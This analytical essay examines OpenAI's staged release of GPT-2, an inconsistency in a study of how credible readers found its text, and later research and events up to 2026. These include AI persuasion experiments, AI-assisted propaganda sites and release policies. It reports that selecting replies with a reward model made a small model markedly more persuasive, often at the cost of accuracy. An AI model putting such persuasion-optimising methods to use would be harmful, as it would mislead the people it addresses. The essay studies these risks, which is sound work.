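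A gap of 61 points is hard to reconcile with the published means. On an index of whole numbers from 1 to 10, the difference between two means equals the sum of the gaps at every score from 1 to 9. In the same table, no gap in the opposite direction exceeds 5.5 points, so the means must differ by at least 0.61 − 8 × 0.055, or about 0.17. The published means of 6.65 and 6.72 differ by only 0.07. The October means satisfy this minimum but do not fit the gap well either. If the scores had followed bell curves with the reported spread, a 61-point gap would have put the means more than three points apart. One possible explanation, which is only a guess, is that the researchers at some stage scaled the smallest model's scores differently from the others.

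Neither the article's notes nor its appendix explains the change from 6.07 to 6.65. Kreps and colleagues posted a preprint in February 2020 and revised it that September, so they had several occasions to correct an error. Their 2021 summary of the paper omits the automated test, and OpenAI's announcement still gives 6.07. Anyone can recompute the means from the survey data and code in the Harvard Dataverse, a public archive. Until someone explains the change, the smallest model's score is a poor basis for any conclusion about model size. The comparison between the two larger models, on which OpenAI relied, hardly changed.

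### OpenAI's other reasons

OpenAI had several other grounds for its decision. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, documentation or actual cases. By then the 355-million model had been public for about six months and the 774-million model for less than three. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that less skilled abusers were a less immediate threat than they had thought, partly because it was still difficult to get consistently convincing messages from the model without human supervision. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

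OpenAI released a new detector with the model. It recognised the full model's text with about 95% accuracy in tests where half the passages were human-written, which OpenAI thought too low for the detector to be used alone. Accuracy reached 90% only for passages of about 70 words or more, so the detector was weakest on the short comments that Zelikman had worried about in February. OpenAI also found that detectors trained on small models' text did worse on larger models' text, so defenders need samples from the largest model. That need was not a reason to publish the weights, because OpenAI had been publishing samples from all four models since May. The findings of OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute pointed towards risk.

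By November, the beneficial uses of GPT-2 included a text adventure game, AI Dungeon, and the writing and programming tools that OpenAI had cited in August. Nobody had measured how much the full model would improve them.

Replication was the strongest reason to release the full model. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, reproduced GPT-2 and planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published theirs in August, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that secrecy would no longer work, since motivated people could reproduce the results whatever OpenAI did. Once a similar model is public, withholding the original protects people only from abusers who cannot find the copy or who need a better one. That would have been a good reason to release the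 full model even if readers had found its text much more credible than that of the 774-million-parameter model. Without the copies, the survey would have been weak support for an irreversible decision, because it could not rule out a half-point difference in credibility between the two models.

OpenAI also had a reason to release the full model that did not depend on evidence about GPT-2. Other developers had released larger language models since August, but OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release, and completing the example required releasing the last model. The credibility scores probably made it easier to defend a decision that OpenAI was already close to making.

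### How independent was the study?

Although Kreps paid for the research, she and McCain worked under OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement and its review of manuscripts. OpenAI also generated all 900 stories for Experiment 3, including those from the two models that were already public and that the researchers could have run themselves. The October report does not give the sampling settings, which affect how varied and coherent GPT-2's text is. Drawing 200 of each model's 300 stories at random prevented anyone from choosing the best ones, but it could not correct for settings that suited one model better than another.

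Some of the people who produced the evidence also used it. OpenAI's release report lists Kreps and McCain as authors, and they wrote its passage on how people perceive machine-written text. Brundage, who had publicly defended the decision to withhold the model, co-wrote both that report and the journal article. OpenAI had therefore helped to carry out, and would help to publish, the work it cited from "our partners at Cornell University".

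There is no sign that OpenAI steered the results. They had made the company more cautious in August, and the published paper contradicts a number in OpenAI's announcement, which a company managing its message is unlikely to have wanted. Outsiders, though, had little chance to check the work before the November release. A second team could have generated stories with the two public models and repeated the comparison between them, which might have exposed the problem with the smallest model's score. But to repeat the comparison that the release depended on, it would have needed OpenAI's permission to use the largest model.

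## Later tests of AI-written text and later release decisions, 2020 to 2026

Kreps and colleagues published their study in November 2020, six months after OpenAI described GPT-3. That model has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest GPT-2. The researchers predicted that models such as GPT-3 were unlikely to be "many orders of magnitude more capable".

Their credibility index could not have proved them wrong. It stops at 10, and the largest GPT-2 averaged 6.91, so even a perfect model could have gained only 3.09 points, far less than the tenfold increase that an order of magnitude requires. Counting only scores of 9 or 10 leaves slightly more room. Of the 207 people who read that model's stories, 38 gave such a score, so a model that earned one from everyone would have had about five times as many. The index also does not measure what a story costs to produce,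 how well an operator can control its subject and slant, or whether a model can answer a reader's objections.

### Telling machine text from human text

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, tested whether people could recognise the model's writing. OpenAI's researchers took the titles and subtitles of 25 stories from the site newser.com and had GPT-3 models of eight sizes write articles of about 200 words from them. A program selected the outputs, so nobody could pick the best. About 80 Americans per model read a mixture of original and generated articles and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one. The researchers left out "I don't know" answers and calculated the percentage of the rest that were right, which would be about 50% if people were guessing.

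Readers correctly judged whether an article was AI-written 76% of the time for the smallest model (125 million parameters), 62% for one with 2.7 billion, and 52% for the full GPT-3 (95% confidence interval 49% to 54%). They scored 86% on articles that the researchers had made bad on purpose, so inattention alone does not explain the lower scores. With articles of about 500 words, accuracy on the full model was still 52%.

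Kreps and colleagues had concluded that people largely cannot distinguish AI-written text from human text, although their study did not ask readers to tell the two apart. The GPT-3 test supports that conclusion for GPT-3. It supports it less for GPT-2, because readers still did better than chance with a GPT-3-family model nearly twice the size of the largest GPT-2, though the two families differ in more than size. The results also varied widely between stories, as they had in the 2019 pilot. Readers judged GPT-3's report on a split in the United Methodist Church correctly 12% of the time, compared with 61% for a rambling item about the actor Joaquin Phoenix's dinner jacket.

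### Persuasion by a single message

Experiment 2 had found no effect of GPT-2's stories on opinions about immigration. Later researchers tested persuasion more directly by asking models to argue for a position. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared articles by foreign propagandists with articles by GPT-3 and measured whether American readers agreed with the propaganda's main claim. GPT-3's articles were highly persuasive. When a person edited the prompt or selected among the outputs, they were even more persuasive and in some conditions matched the originals. Kreps and McCain had likewise assumed in their pilot that a human editor could improve the results.

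The best evidence on model size comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. In spring 2024 they asked 25,982 American adults how far they agreed with one of ten policy positions. A control group answered straight away. Everyone else first read a message of about 200 words in favour of the position, written by a person or by one of 24 language models. The models ranged from one with 70 million parameters to the commercial systems GPT-4-Turbo and Claude-3-Opus. Each model wrote 30 messages so that its score would not depend on a single one.

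A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 percentage points towards the position it argued for. One of the ten positions, that the United States should adopt more border restrictions, was close to the subject of Experiment 2. That experiment's null result came from news reports, which do not openly argue for a policy, so it is a poor guide to how well a model can persuade when asked to.

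Larger models persuaded people more, by an amount that the researchers first estimated with a logarithmic formula:

change in persuasive effect = 1.26 × ln(new size / old size)

By this formula, a tenfold increase in parameters adds about 2.9 points and a doubling adds about 0.9. The step from the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to the 1.5-billion-parameter version would add about 0.8. Each doubling adds the same amount but takes more parameters than the last, which is what the researchers mean by diminishing returns. OpenAI had claimed diminishing returns in 2019 based on three averages that could not establish them. This experiment supports the claim much better, although it measured persuasion instead of credibility and used models that the researchers had trained to follow instructions.

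Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether each message was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the correct side, to see if this explained why larger models were more persuasive. After they controlled for these qualities, model size was no longer a statistically significant predictor of persuasiveness, and the largest models already scored the maximum on these checks. The researchers note that the experiment was not designed to establish causes. But if their explanation is right, the sizes of GPT-2 would have differed mainly in how often they produced usable text, and picking outputs by hand hides that difference.

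The 2020 forecast holds up fairly well for single messages. On the best-fitting curve, a model with 30 trillion parameters would be only 1.25 points more persuasive than one with 300 billion. But a curve that fitted somewhat less well implies a gain of perhaps 5 points, and the researchers note that the difference could matter in an election.

### Persuasion in conversation

GPT-2 could continue a text but was not built to hold a discussion. A larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of two to ten turns, averaging nine minutes. The researchers compared participants' final opinions with those of people who had no such conversation.

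A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 3.6 points more. For GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later. The GPT-2 study could not measure the effect of conversation because its respondents read one text and could not reply.

Model size again mattered less than other factors. Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves, were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also built a reward model, a program that predicts which reply will change a person's mind most, and used it to choose from at least 12 replies the language model generated at each turn. According to the July 2025 preprint, this method raised the effect of an open model with 8 billion parameters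 from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

This procedure automates what Kreps and McCain did by hand when they kept the best few of 20 texts. OpenAI had hoped in 2019 that the need for human supervision would hold back less skilled propagandists, but once someone has trained a reward model, the selection takes no human labour. A developer who tests an open model only as published may therefore underestimate how persuasive other people can make it.

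The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to argue with facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. With every method combined, the researchers estimated a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, with 30% of the claims inaccurate. But telling one model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive, so the errors look like a by-product of packing an argument with claims. As in the 2019 study, where readers explained away GPT-2's mistakes in their comments, people could be won over by text that was partly wrong.

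The advantage of conversation is disputed. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that messages that drew Americans into an interaction were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues had a far larger sample, which should count for more, but they paid their participants. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) reports the researchers' caveat that the effect in ordinary life may depend on how willing people are to hold long political conversations. A propagandist can more easily show people an article they did not ask for than draw them into a nine-minute debate.

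### Propaganda campaigns that used AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines what propagandists gain from a language model in practice, which experiments cannot show. It compares one operation before and after it adopted a model. The website DC Weekly posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023 it copied articles almost word for word, mostly from the partisan site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. On 20 September it began to publish rewritten versions of stories from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could tell that a language model had rewritten them because the operators left some of the model's notes in the published text. One note named GPT-3 as the author, and another mentioned a cynical tone towards the US government.

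After the change, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier earlier period. It also covered a wider range of subjects, because the operators no longer needed sources that already shared their slant. The researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period. Readers found the website equally credible in both periods. The AI-assisted articles were slightly less persuasive than the copied ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

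The result agrees with Kreps and McCain's finding that machine-written news could be about as credible as human-written news. The operators gained volume and control, which the credibility index doesn't measure. Because the evidence is a comparison over time, it could reflect other changes the operators may have made in the same month. It also covers only one website.

DC Weekly's best-known success was a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated the story on social media. Wack and colleagues think the routine articles served mainly to make the site look genuine. Kreps and McCain had imagined GPT-2 finishing a false story, whereas DC Weekly used a language model to write most of the articles that surrounded one.

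More recent cases also show AI in a supporting role. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) described operators who typically combined AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. The company's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covered a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that used invented journalists. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that they used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, but that local employees who apparently did not know whom they worked for wrote much of what the centre published.

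NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the Russian accounts seem to have used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. OpenAI found that efforts to place false stories in established media had apparently reached more people than efforts built on fake social media accounts. This suggests that distribution limits a campaign more than prose quality does. But OpenAI can investigate only the accounts it detects on its own services, and it cannot see how people use open models on their own computers.

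### Release policy after GPT-2

OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's weights. From June 2020 it let developers use the model through an API, an interface to a model running on the company's own computers. Unlike with GPT-2, OpenAI could observe some of the misuse directly, instead of reading forums where people talked about it, and could close accounts.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022), with Brundage as first author, reported that the company had stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse GPT-3, often for purposes it had not expected or had thought would be rare. Examples included spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation, and it had limited the length of GPT-3's outputs because earlier influence operations had involved long misleading articles. A pilot study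 then showed that the limits had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to believe that short posts drawing attention to misleading content could be the greater risk.

Zelikman had made a similar argument about short comments in 2019. If he and OpenAI were right, Kreps and McCain had tested the less dangerous kind of text. But OpenAI published no statistics with its account, and spam is probably easier to notice than a careful government operation. DC Weekly's use of GPT-3 a year and a half later shows that keeping a model's weights private does not stop propagandists from using it.

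OpenAI later listed the dangerous capabilities it would test for in its Preparedness Framework. The list originally included persuasion, but OpenAI removed that category in April 2025, three months before Hackenburg and colleagues released their preprint on conversation. That August, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Before the release, its staff fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate how capable an attacker could make it. This test was more demanding than any OpenAI had applied to GPT-2's weights, but it did not cover fake news, the danger that had delayed GPT-2.

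In November 2026, Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, set different access rules for different users. Its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes one underlying model under two names. Fable is open to the public and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. This resembles OpenAI's partner access of 2019, except that OpenAI's partners studied whether GPT-2 was safe to release, while Mythos users want the model for their own work.

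### The 2025 dispute and the burden of proof

In March 2025, a month before dropping persuasion from its framework, OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it had once expected artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks, to arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, the only way to prepare was to practise by treating existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI gave its decision to withhold GPT-2 as an example. It now expected continuous progress and favoured iterative deployment, which means releasing successive systems and learning from how people use them.

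Brundage, who had left the company, objected publicly. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes him as writing that GPT-2 "was released incrementally, with lessons shared at each step", and that this foreshadowed iterative deployment. He wrote that none of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden leap. He worried more that OpenAI was setting a future standard under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them" and otherwise keep releasing. He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

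The events of 2019 mostly support Brundage's account. OpenAI published four models over nine months, reported what it had learned, and in February cited specific misuses, such as fake news and phishing, as its reasons for caution. But it also called the decision an experiment and hoped to set a precedent, which is close to its later description of the release as a rehearsal. It is harder to judge whether the caution was "outsized", because although OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse by November 2019, nobody knows what would have happened if it had published everything in February.

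When the evidence is weak, a release decision can depend on who has to prove what. Experiment 3 could not rule out that the largest GPT-2 was half a point more credible than the next largest, or that it was no more credible at all. Suppose a rise of half a point would be unacceptable. If the developer must show that the rise is smaller than that, it can't do so from these results, and the model stays private. If critics must instead show that credibility rose at all, they can't do so either, and the developer releases the model.

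OpenAI's best argument against making developers prove a model is safe before release is that some evidence exists only afterward. Its staff did not foresee how common medical spam would be and found out only when people used GPT-3. A developer also cannot rule out every misuse, and honest users go without the model while it tries. These points are strong when a model runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can withdraw it, but weaker when the weights are published.

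Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, told Nolan that learning from use exposes the public to the first failures, even with hosted models. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative added that iterative deployment works best when developers release often and change little each time, but he doubted that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little.

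A burden of proof is also easier to justify when the party bearing it can get the evidence. If the true difference between the two GPT-2 models was the published 0.21 points, surveying about 700 readers per model instead of about 200 would have given an 80% chance of ruling out a half-point rise. Before publishing the weights, OpenAI could have asked for such a survey, but its critics had no way to run one.
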